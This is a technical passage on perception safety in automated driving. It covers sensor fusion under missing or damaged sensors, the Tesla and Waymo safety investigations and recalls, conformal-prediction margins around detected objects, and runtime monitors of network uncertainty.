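| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detects almost nothing, even with all six cameras working. The result for UniBEV, a network designed to cope with missing sensors, shows that the images contain far more usable information than BEVFusion extracts. Essl and colleagues trained their own version on a mixture of examples with both sensor types, only lidar and only cameras, which improved both single-sensor results without reducing normal accuracy. Some other designs can't run at all with a sensor missing. According to *CrossRay3D* (2025), TransFusion fails without lidar because of its two-stage design, and SparseFusion needs additional parts to work if either sensor type is completely absent.

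Short interruptions in sensor data can also greatly reduce detection accuracy. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) randomly and independently dropped camera and lidar data on nuScenes. When each sensor type had a 30% chance of dropping out, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 0.687 to 0.433, and at 50% it fell to 0.277. At the 30% rate, both sensor types are missing 9% of the time, when no method of combining current data can help. Li and colleagues therefore added a module that predicts the missing features from the previous six frames. For another network, CMT, this raised mAP at the 30% rate from 0.429 to 0.588. But a prediction from old frames can't reveal a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van after the data stopped.

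A damaged sensor can harm detection more than a missing one. Dong and colleagues simulated eight kinds of sensor damage on nuScenes. When they removed most of the lidar's beams, BEVFusion's score fell from 0.692 to 0.121 and SparseFusion's from 0.705 to 0.052. UniBEV's fell to 0.256, below the 0.350 that Essl and colleagues report for UniBEV with no lidar. The two teams ran separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that UniBEV would have done better with the damaged lidar switched off. Camera damage had a much smaller effect, and BEVFusion still scored 0.626 after losing all six cameras. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar data than from corrupted camera data.

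Fusion can still be very useful when conditions weaken a sensor without disabling it. When Dong and colleagues compared networks in simulated fog, the best camera-only network scored 0.328, the best lidar-only network 0.438, and the best networks combining the two 0.679. In simulated snow, the corresponding scores were 0.057, 0.559 and 0.655.

The K-Radar dataset includes real fog, rain, sleet and heavy snow. Paek and Kong trained one network on all seven possible combinations of camera, lidar and 4D radar, then tested how well it detected cars. Average precision was 0.793 with all three sensors, 0.776 without the camera and 0.589 without the lidar. In heavy snow, it was 0.545 with lidar alone, 0.565 with radar alone and 0.654 with both, so each must have helped detect some cars that the other missed.

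The camera alone reached only 0.148 across all conditions. This is weak evidence of what a good camera system can do, because the network used one forward-facing camera and its camera encoder was trained only on scenes in clear or overcast weather. All these results come from research networks, but they show that adding sensors doesn't by itself provide a fallback, and that a network performs much better when a sensor is missing if it was trained for that situation.

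### When lidar reports an obstacle and the camera does not

A system with separate channels has to decide what to do when they disagree. For example, the lidar network may report an obstacle 40 metres ahead where the camera network reports nothing.

The software first checks whether the sensors really disagree or whether it failed to match two boxes for the same object. It then checks whether the camera could have seen the object. A missing camera detection means little if the location is outside the image, behind a parked van or obscured by glare.

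If the camera had a clear view, the software can weigh the two results with Bayes' rule. The odds that an object is there equal the odds before either result, multiplied by one factor for each sensor:

$$\text{odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{lidar reports} \mid \text{object})}{P(\text{lidar reports} \mid \text{no object})} \times \frac{P(\text{camera misses} \mid \text{object})}{P(\text{camera silent} \mid \text{no object})}$$

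Suppose the prior odds that an object is present are 1 to 100, and the lidar network reports an object where the camera network reports nothing. The lidar network reports 95% of real objects and raises a false alarm at 1% of empty places, so its report multiplies the odds by 95. The camera network misses 10% of real objects and correctly reports nothing at 98% of empty places, so its result multiplies the odds by about 0.10. The resulting odds are about 0.097, a probability of 9%. If glare raises the camera network's miss rate to 80%, the same two results give a probability of 44%. The system therefore needs a current estimate of how well each sensor is working, which runtime monitors are meant to provide.

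A third sensor can help determine whether the object is real. If radar returns an echo from 80% of real objects and 5% of empty places, an echo from the same spot raises the probability that the object is real from 9% to 61%. These figures are invented, and the calculation also assumes that the sensors err independently. If they share errors, it would overstate the certainty, as voting does.

A 9% probability that an obstacle is real may justify braking. At that probability, braking does less harm on average than driving on if a collision would be more than about ten times as bad as needless braking. The car can also ease off and wait for the next lidar scan before deciding whether to brake harder. At ten scans a second, the wait is 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If the obstacle persists or radar confirms it, the car brakes harder. If it was a puff of exhaust,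 the lidar points soon disperse.

As with voting, a system that accepts an obstacle from either channel also accepts the false alarms of both. Lidar can report spray or steam as a solid object, and a camera network can mistake a life-size picture of a person on a bus for a real pedestrian. If the vehicle always follows the camera network when the two disagree, it avoids braking for spray, but the lidar no longer protects a person whom the camera network misses.

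### The dispute over camera-only driving

Conflicting readings are central to Tesla's case for using cameras alone. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict. Musk has also argued that people drive by sight, so cameras with a good enough network should be sufficient.

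Cost and data are the other reasons. Tesla sells cars to private owners, so every extra sensor adds to the price of millions of vehicles. Those vehicles also supply camera footage for training. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, quotes a company post that says the global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 200 million miles a day. Tesla concludes in the post that its system can react safely to any strange situation, however rare, and NHTSA asks the company whether this is accurate.

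Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar on its robotaxis. The main argument for combining them is that they rely on different physics, so radar and lidar keep working when darkness or glare stops a camera from seeing. Their fields of view also overlap, so one sensor can cover places that another can't see. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, goes further by separating the sensors into two channels, a design it calls True Redundancy. One channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each has to be able to detect all relevant objects by itself. Mobileye also expects this separation to reduce the testing needed.

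The experiments above partly support Musk's point about conflicts, since a damaged lidar worsened the performance of networks that still had good images. But this problem arises mainly when the sensors are fused inside one network. A system with separate channels can give the damaged sensor less weight or ignore it. Removing the other sensors eliminates the disagreements, but the camera network's errors remain, and the car has one less way to detect them.

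The cost argument is stronger for private cars than for robotaxis, which can spread the price of a sensor over many paid trips. It has weakened as lidar has become cheaper. A rooftop lidar for test cars cost around $75,000 in the early 2010s. In 2024, the Chinese maker Hesai announced that it would sell a production-car model for under $200. Robotaxis still need several sensors, although Waymo's sixth-generation hardware has 13 cameras and 4 lidars, down from 29 cameras and 5 lidars.

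More training data helps a network interpret rare objects and unusual behaviour, but it helps much less when light from an object never reaches the camera. A network can learn to make better use of a faint outline in fog. If there is no outline, it can only detect that visibility is too poor, so that the vehicle can slow down or warn the driver.

### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system in the sense used here, because a driver must supervise it at all times and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras and to alert the driver. Federal investigators are examining this warning function.

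NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. When it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

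Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, and found in its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA did not know in March which cars had the updated warning software, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Even a very large fleet therefore doesn't guarantee a complete record of failures.

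The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA made 24 requests, including one for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter does not include its contents. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

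NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including the one on "Radar Saves Us". The analysis still appeared to be open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it, and NHTSA has not made a final defect finding. The nine crashes indicate that the cameras and the software meant to detect the cameras' limits failed in the same conditions, but there is no comparison group from which to estimate how many of the crashes radar would have prevented.

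A supervising driver is also a hedge against perception errors, but a late warning leaves the driver little time to respond. Tesla's Cybercab, also camera-only, lacks this hedge because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began carrying passengers in it commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards.

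### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

Waymo's system drives without a supervising driver, so its sensors and software have to handle such situations. In May 2025, the company recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was injured. The remedy was a software release that Waymo had already installed across the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. Waymo says the release made such collisions much less likely.

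Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection, but the field for the cause is blank. Waymo corrected the problem with new software and no new sensors, so the existing sensors were probably collecting enough data about many of the barriers, and the weakness was at least partly in how the software interpreted or used the data.

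Channels that rely on different physics can still fail together, for example when a chain hangs across a driveway. A camera network may never have learned to treat a chain as an obstacle, while a lidar network may discard a thin line of points as noise. The lidar's resolution may also contribute. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 5 centimetres at 30 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick returns only scattered points.

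Two later recalls involved driving decisions as well as detection. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Adding another sensor is unlikely to fix this second problem, because the car has already detected the water.

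## Enlarging detections to cover position errors

Extra networks and sensors mainly help when one channel misses an object or reports one that isn't there. But a network can also detect an object and draw its box slightly too small or too far to one side. The planner then treats the part of the object outside the box as free space and may steer the car into it. One hedge is to add a margin to each box so that the whole object lies inside. A small program between the network and the planner can do this without retraining the network.

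*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) defines a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. The usual accuracy measures are more lenient. At the common IoU threshold of 0.5, a box can count as correct even if it leaves out half the person.

### A margin derived from overlap

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, worked out how large the margin has to be for boxes in a camera image. They assume that the IoU between the predicted and the true box never falls below some value t. Their program keeps the centre of the predicted box fixed and multiplies its width and height by a factor k. The smallest factor that always works is

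$$k = \frac{2-t}{t}$$

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the predicted box matches the true box's height and left edge but covers only a fraction t of its width ℓ, so the IoU is t. The predicted box's half-width is tℓ/2, but to reach the true right edge from its centre it needs a half-width of tℓ/2 + (1 − t)ℓ. Dividing the second by the first gives k. Schuster and colleagues prove that no other arrangement with an IoU of at least t needs a larger factor.

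At t = 0.5, k is 3. If the network draws a box 25 centimetres wide around one half of a 50-centimetre-wide pedestrian, tripling the box makes it just reach the person's far side. As long as the assumption about IoU holds, the enlarged box always contains the object. However, the program also triples boxes that were already accurate, so a car 1.8 metres wide gets a box 5.4 metres wide, which is wider than a traffic lane.

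Schuster and colleagues compared this worst case with the factors that a small YOLO detector actually needed for the widths of cars in CARLA images:

| Minimum IoU | Factor that always works | Largest factor needed | Average factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Most boxes needed very little enlargement. However, these measurements come from the images used to train the detector, which would probably be less precise on new images. If a developer uses the measured factors, the boxes are smaller but the proof no longer applies.

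The main weakness of the proof is its assumption that the IoU will never fall below t on a new image, which no test can show. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption because it allows some boxes to fail and controls how often they do.

### Conformal prediction

The method needs a calibration set, a collection of n labelled objects that the developers didn't use for training. For detected objects, it works as follows:

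1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match its boxes to the labelled ones.
2. For each object, calculate the error s, the number of pixels by which the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box.
3. Choose the share α of objects that may end up partly outside their enlarged boxes.
4. Sort the errors and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the margin q. The brackets mean rounding up.
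5. While driving, move all four edges of every new box outwards by q pixels.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use this definition of the error, with hats marking the predicted edges and vertical positions counted downwards from the top of the image:

$$s = \max\left(\hat{x}_{left}-x_{left},\ \hat{y}_{top}-y_{top},\ x_{right}-\hat{x}_{right},\ y_{bottom}-\hat{y}_{bottom}\right)$$

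The enlarged box then contains a new object with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee requires the calibration objects and the new object to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of appearance is equally likely. Objects drawn at random from the same streets and weather satisfy this.

Suppose a developer has 99 calibration errors and chooses α = 0.1. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the margin is the 90th smallest error. Under exchangeability, the new object's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when sorted with the other 99. In 90 of these positions it is no larger than the margin, so the enlarged box contains the object with 90% probability.

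Suppose the 90th smallest error is 6 pixels. The width of one pixel at a given distance is that distance divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a pixel spans 2.5 centimetres at 30 metres, so a 6-pixel margin adds 15 centimetres on each side. The box around a pedestrian half a metre wide grows from 20 to 32 pixels, or from 50 to 80 centimetres.

The margin at the bottom of the box can have a larger effect because some systems estimate distance from the point where the box meets the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 metres away appear 60 pixels below the horizon. Lowering the box's bottom edge by 6 pixels reduces the estimated distance to 27.3 metres, so the car starts braking 2.7 metres earlier.

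Developers can also add the margin directly in three dimensions. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) represents obstacles as ellipsoids and uses calibration data to inflate them until each contains all of the obstacle's true points with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any detector, because a worse one produces larger calibration errors and therefore a larger margin. An apparent software fault illustrates this. Andéol and colleagues reported that the boxes of one YOLO detector grew by a factor of 3.87 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) reran the code in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the factor was 1.30. They suspect that the published code misplaces boxes when it processes several images of different sizes together, and they reproduced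 the excessive growth for one configuration on a small subset. The overall error rate was within its 10% budget in both the published result and the rerun. Coverage can therefore be good even when the boxes are badly placed, so developers also need to check the size of the margin.

Small values of α require a lot of data. With α = 0.001, the calibration set needs at least 999 objects, because with fewer the rank given by the formula is larger than the number of errors in the list. Research papers usually aim for 90% coverage, which is low for a car. At that level, if there are ten objects around the car and their errors are independent, all ten lie inside their boxes only 35% of the time. In many of the failures, the object will stick out by only a pixel or two, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far it can stick out.

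### Coverage and box growth on driving data

A fixed margin adds the same number of pixels to every box, however clear or blurred the object is. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) compared it with a scaled margin. Their network also estimates an uncertainty σ for each edge. They divide each calibration error by σ, select q from the results as before, and use q × σ as the margin, so edges with higher estimated uncertainty get a larger margin.

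They tested both on KITTI and BDD100K, two collections of ordinary driving images, and on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They allowed a 10% error rate for each of the box's four edges. Since any edge can fail, the guaranteed coverage of the whole box was only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%.

| Dataset | Coverage, fixed margin | IoU, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | IoU, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
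| KITTI | 75% | 0.75 | 72% | 0.80 |
| BDD100K | 74% | 0.43 | 72% | 0.46 |
| CODA | 72% | 0.45 | 70% | 0.51 |

The IoU here compares the enlarged box with the true one. When the enlarged box contains its object, an IoU of 0.43 means that the box has about 2.3 times the object's area, compared with 1.3 times at 0.75. Scaling the margins made the boxes tighter on all three datasets but reduced coverage by two or three percentage points. At least a quarter of the boxes failed to cover their objects. In a version that also allows for misclassified objects, Ries and colleagues halved the permitted error per edge on KITTI. Coverage with scaled margins rose from 76% to 88%, while the IoU fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

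The detector was trained on BDD100K, so CODA's scenes were unfamiliar to it, but Ries and colleagues calibrated the margins on CODA itself. The CODA result therefore shows that new calibration data can compensate for a detector working outside its usual conditions, but it doesn't show that a margin calibrated on earlier data would still work there.

*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) trains a second, small network to set the margin from features such as a box's size, position and confidence. On COCO, BDD100K and the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, this reduced the average width of the margins by 46% to 54% with coverage close to 90%. But the training target was 90% for small objects and only 85% for large ones. For a car, large objects should have the higher target, because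 objects that look large are often the closest.

The definition of coverage also affects how much the boxes must grow. With another detector on COCO, Andéol and colleagues measured an average growth factor of 1.58 when about 95% of the objects in an image had to lie entirely inside their boxes. The factor was only 1.06 when the boxes had to contain about 95% of the objects' area. The second rule enlarges the boxes much less, but the area left out could be the leg of a pedestrian stepping into the road.

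### Objects that have no box

A margin can't protect a pedestrian for whom the network outputs no box. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) state in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* that their coverage guarantee applies only to objects the network detects. If a detector misses one pedestrian in ten, 90% coverage therefore means that only about 81% of all pedestrians end up inside a box.

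Conformal risk control extends the method to missed objects. It replaces the yes-or-no question of coverage with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of objects in an image that the detector misses. The developer then calibrates the confidence threshold τ, below which the system discards detections. For n calibration images with an average loss of R(τ), the rule selects the highest threshold that satisfies

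$$\frac{n}{n+1}R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term accounts for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 images and a budget of α = 0.2, the average loss on the calibration images can be at most 19.2%. If the next image is exchangeable with them, the expected share of missed objects is no more than 20%.

Andéol and colleagues calibrate the threshold first and the margin second. Their threshold losses compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so a phantom box can offset a missed pedestrian. Taylor and colleagues use a stricter loss that requires each object to have a matching box.

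Neither version can recover an object that produces no detection at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001 and still found no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects, so this detector can't meet a 10% budget. Not all of these misses are dangerous, but the car needs another sensor or a different network to detect such objects.

### Averages and rare groups

Coverage is an average over all objects, so coverage of a rare group can fall far below it. Suppose 98% of the objects on a road are cars and 2% are wheelchair users. If the enlarged boxes cover 91% of the cars and 41% of the wheelchair users, overall coverage is still the guaranteed 90%.

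Fixed margins had a similar problem in tests by Timans and colleagues on BDD100K. A margin wide enough for small objects was too narrow for large ones, whose pixel errors are larger, so coverage of large objects fell well below the 90% target. Scaling the margin by the disagreement within an ensemble of detectors made coverage more even, but requires running several networks.

The coverage guarantee cannot hold for every individual object without assumptions about the data, according to proofs cited in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024). A realistic alternative is to divide the calibration set into groups and calculate a separate margin for each. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this Mondrian conformal prediction and gives a coverage guarantee of 1 − α within every group. Timans and colleagues did this for six classes,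 including people, bicycles and trucks, and reached 90% coverage in each.

The margin depends on the object's class, which the network may get wrong. Timans and colleagues therefore produce a set of plausible classes that contains the true one 99% of the time, then use the largest margin of any class in the set. This protects a cyclist whom the network misclassifies as a pedestrian, but makes many boxes larger than necessary.

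Small groups are a harder problem because actual coverage varies more between calibration sets when each set has fewer objects. With a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration objects and about 1 point for 999. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of roughly 1,000 objects per class, which their datasets don't reach for every class. Repeated frames of the same object don't solve this, since a thousand frames of one parked van provide little more calibration data than a single frame.

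Groups can also overlap, as with cyclists and objects at night. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to such cases. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) controls the average risk within each subgroup, but the method was highly conservative in its tests, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. None of these methods helps a group that the developers didn't think of.

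### Changed weather

A margin calibrated in sunshine isn't guaranteed to hold in fog, because the new objects aren't exchangeable with the calibration objects. Taylor and colleagues measured this effect on the confidence threshold, with a limit of 20% for missed objects. A YOLO detector calibrated on clear days in BDD100K missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a detector with a single threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog. They didn't test margins this way, but margins depend on the same exchangeability assumption.

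Calibrating each condition separately brought the detector back within its budget, but produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in DAWN and between 43 and 117 at night in BDD100K. A tracker or a second sensor could remove some of these phantom objects, but no planner could brake for all of them, so the guarantee is close to useless in practice for night driving with this detector.

Separate calibration also requires the car to recognise the current conditions, which is a task for runtime monitors. Darkness is easy to detect, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably distinguish fog. Another option is to give more weight to calibration images that resemble the current ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the error bound then contains a term for the remaining difference between calibration and current conditions, and its size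 is unknown in practice.

### Needless braking

Larger boxes also reach into the car's path more often. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. It passes a parked car of the same width that stands half a metre outside the lane. If the program triples the width of the parked car's box, the box extends 45 centimetres into the moving car's path, and the ADS brakes unnecessarily. With the 15-centimetre margin from the conformal example, the box stays out of the path.

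Part of the margin may be redundant, because planners already keep some distance from obstacles. Schuster and colleagues subtract this buffer from the enlargement. If the planner leaves a distance X on each side and W is the greatest width that an object of this class can present to the camera, the remaining factor is

$$k_{rest} = \max\left(k - \frac{2X}{W},\ 1\right)$$

A buffer of 50 centimetres reduces the enlargement factor for cars only slightly, from 3 to 2.87, because the largest car that German law allows measures 7.43 metres across its diagonal. For pedestrians up to a metre wide, the same buffer would reduce the factor to 2. More precise boxes help much more. If the IoU never falls below 0.9, a buffer of about 82 centimetres makes any further enlargement of cars unnecessary.

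Margins that adapt to the situation can restrict movement less without reducing safety. Kumar and colleagues tested this with simulated indoor robots whose sensors missed some obstacles. With a fixed conformal margin, the robots reached their goal in 87.8% of trials, and their paths were 12.2% longer than without a margin. With a learned margin, they succeeded in 91.5% of trials and their paths were only 4.5% longer, because the margin widened at doorways and corners and shrank in open space. A car on a road has less freedom to choose another path, so an excessive margin would more often make it brake.

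Taylor and colleagues propose that the developer choose in advance λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system then keeps a box if the probability that it is real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. A second model estimates this probability from the detector's outputs, and its estimates were accurate on average on BDD100K. In the DAWN fog images, however, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so in fog the rule would discard some boxes it should keep.

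## Runtime monitors for uncertain or unfamiliar inputs

Several of the hedges described so far need a current estimate of how reliable a perception network is, for example to give a camera less weight in glare or to apply a wider margin in fog. A runtime monitor computes this estimate while the car drives. It receives some combination of the sensor data, the network's internal values, the network's output and other information such as the car's speed or position. It turns these into a score for each frame or detection and compares the score with a threshold. It outputs either the score or an alarm that makes other software discard the detection, slow the car or start a fallback.

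On the road, a monitor has no correct answer to compare with the network's output, so it has to look for indirect signs of error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the signs they use. Some check whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), usually with fixed rules about position, speed or weather. Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors check the network's internal values or output for signs of an error, whether or not the input is unusual.

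Their test case is a network that finds runways for landing aircraft. The ODD check and the check for unfamiliar input run before the network, and the error check runs after it. Even a rule-based ODD check takes some care to set up. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset met the flight conditions the researchers had specified.

### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest monitor rejects any detection whose confidence is below a threshold. This works only if confidence reflects how often the network is right. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort n detections into M groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct detections, and average the gaps in proportion to group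 size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 detections have an average confidence of 0.95 but 90% are correct, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 but 50% are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, the raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example give a top confidence of 0.665 instead of 0.867. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of images they didn't use for training. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so it corrects no misclassifications. The constant also may not suit other conditions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception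 Agents* (2026) cites evidence that single-number uncertainty estimates can get worse when conditions shift, and uses intervals instead.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. If a network assigned 0.9 to every detection and was right 90% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but no confidence threshold could separate its errors from its correct detections. ECE also covers only the detections the network makes, so a missed pedestrian doesn't affect it.

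Some monitors use the raw scores directly, because softmax discards their overall level. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 produce the same confidences as 1, −1 and −3. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the sum of the raw scores' exponentials, which is 4.1 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Networks often produce smaller raw scores for unfamiliar objects, so a low value can serve as a warning even when the confidence looks normal.

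### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble can show whether uncertainty comes from the image or from gaps in what the networks have learned. If two networks each give a probability of 0.5 that an object is a pedestrian, their agreement suggests that the image is ambiguous, and a better sensor might help. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the networks have learned different things about such objects, and more training data might help.

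A standard way to separate the two cases uses entropy, H, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. Each ambiguous prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The confident predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.29 bits each, which leaves a disagreement of 0.71 bits.

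A Bayesian neural network produces similar information by treating its weights as uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation, though the saving is mostly in training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, and the monitor keeps doing this on the road, running the network several times on each image. Twenty passes at 30 milliseconds each take 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 8 metres.

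The main weakness, as with voting, is shared gaps in the training data. If every member confidently rates an overturned trailer as background, the disagreement is close to zero. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that there is none. (Conformal prediction, used above to set margins, can also serve as a monitor if it rejects outputs with very wide margins.)

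### Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, estimate uncertainty without using the network's own confidence. Their uncertainty wrapper treats the network as a black box and predicts how often it is wrong in the current circumstances. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes two parts of the wrapper. A scope model estimates whether the car is outside the network's intended area of use, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany. A quality model accounts for factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens.

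The quality model is a decision tree, a series of simple questions that sorts images so that those in the same group have a similar chance of error. One group might contain images with heavy rain and a dirty lens. The developers then count the network's errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate an upper limit for the error rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate "dependable" if it is an upper limit of this kind with a stated confidence level. If a group contains 200 independent images and the network makes no error on them, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%. Engineers can read the tree and check whether its questions make sense, which is much harder with a neural network.

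Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same traffic sign. They took photographs of German signs from a public dataset, added simulated rain, haze, glare, dirt and other defects based on historical weather records, and ran tests on series of ten images. The network misclassified 7.9% of the images. A majority vote over the images seen so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

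Estimating the uncertainty of the combined result was harder. If three images have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, multiplying them gives 0.006, but this assumes that the errors are independent. A dirty lens, for example, affects every image in the series, and in the test the multiplied values were far too low. Taking the highest value, here 0.3, was safe but usually much too cautious.

The extended wrapper instead adds facts about the series to its decision tree, such as the share of images that agree with the majority. It had the best Brier score, 0.036, compared with 0.049 for multiplication. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). For 65.9% of cases, the extended wrapper put the error probability at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

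That limit is less certain than it sounds. The calibration data came from only 392 series of photographs, each reused 28 times with different simulated conditions, so the images are far from independent. The test also left out the scope model, because every image was within the intended area of use. The wrapper can only account for conditions the car can measure.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a related method for automated valet parking. They use a hazard analysis to identify relevant conditions, then combine current observations of those conditions with the perception network's uncertainty in a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of linked events depend on each other.

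### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor needs a description of familiar inputs. Dario and colleagues describe images by four simple properties: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy. They record the normal range of each property in the training images and flag any image that falls outside at least one range. If each range excludes 1% of normal images and the properties are independent, the monitor flags 3.9% of normal images.

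Other monitors measure distance in feature space. The software passes the training images through the network and records the features z from one of its last layers. For each class it stores their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new object is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose two unrelated features both average 5, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If both are 7 for a new object, they are 1 and 4 standard deviations from their averages, so the distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. A simpler method, box abstraction, stores the lowest and highest value of each feature and flags an object if any feature is outside its range. Dario and colleagues class both approaches as out-of-model-scope methods, because an odd feature can result from an unfamiliar object or from a network error on a familiar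 one.

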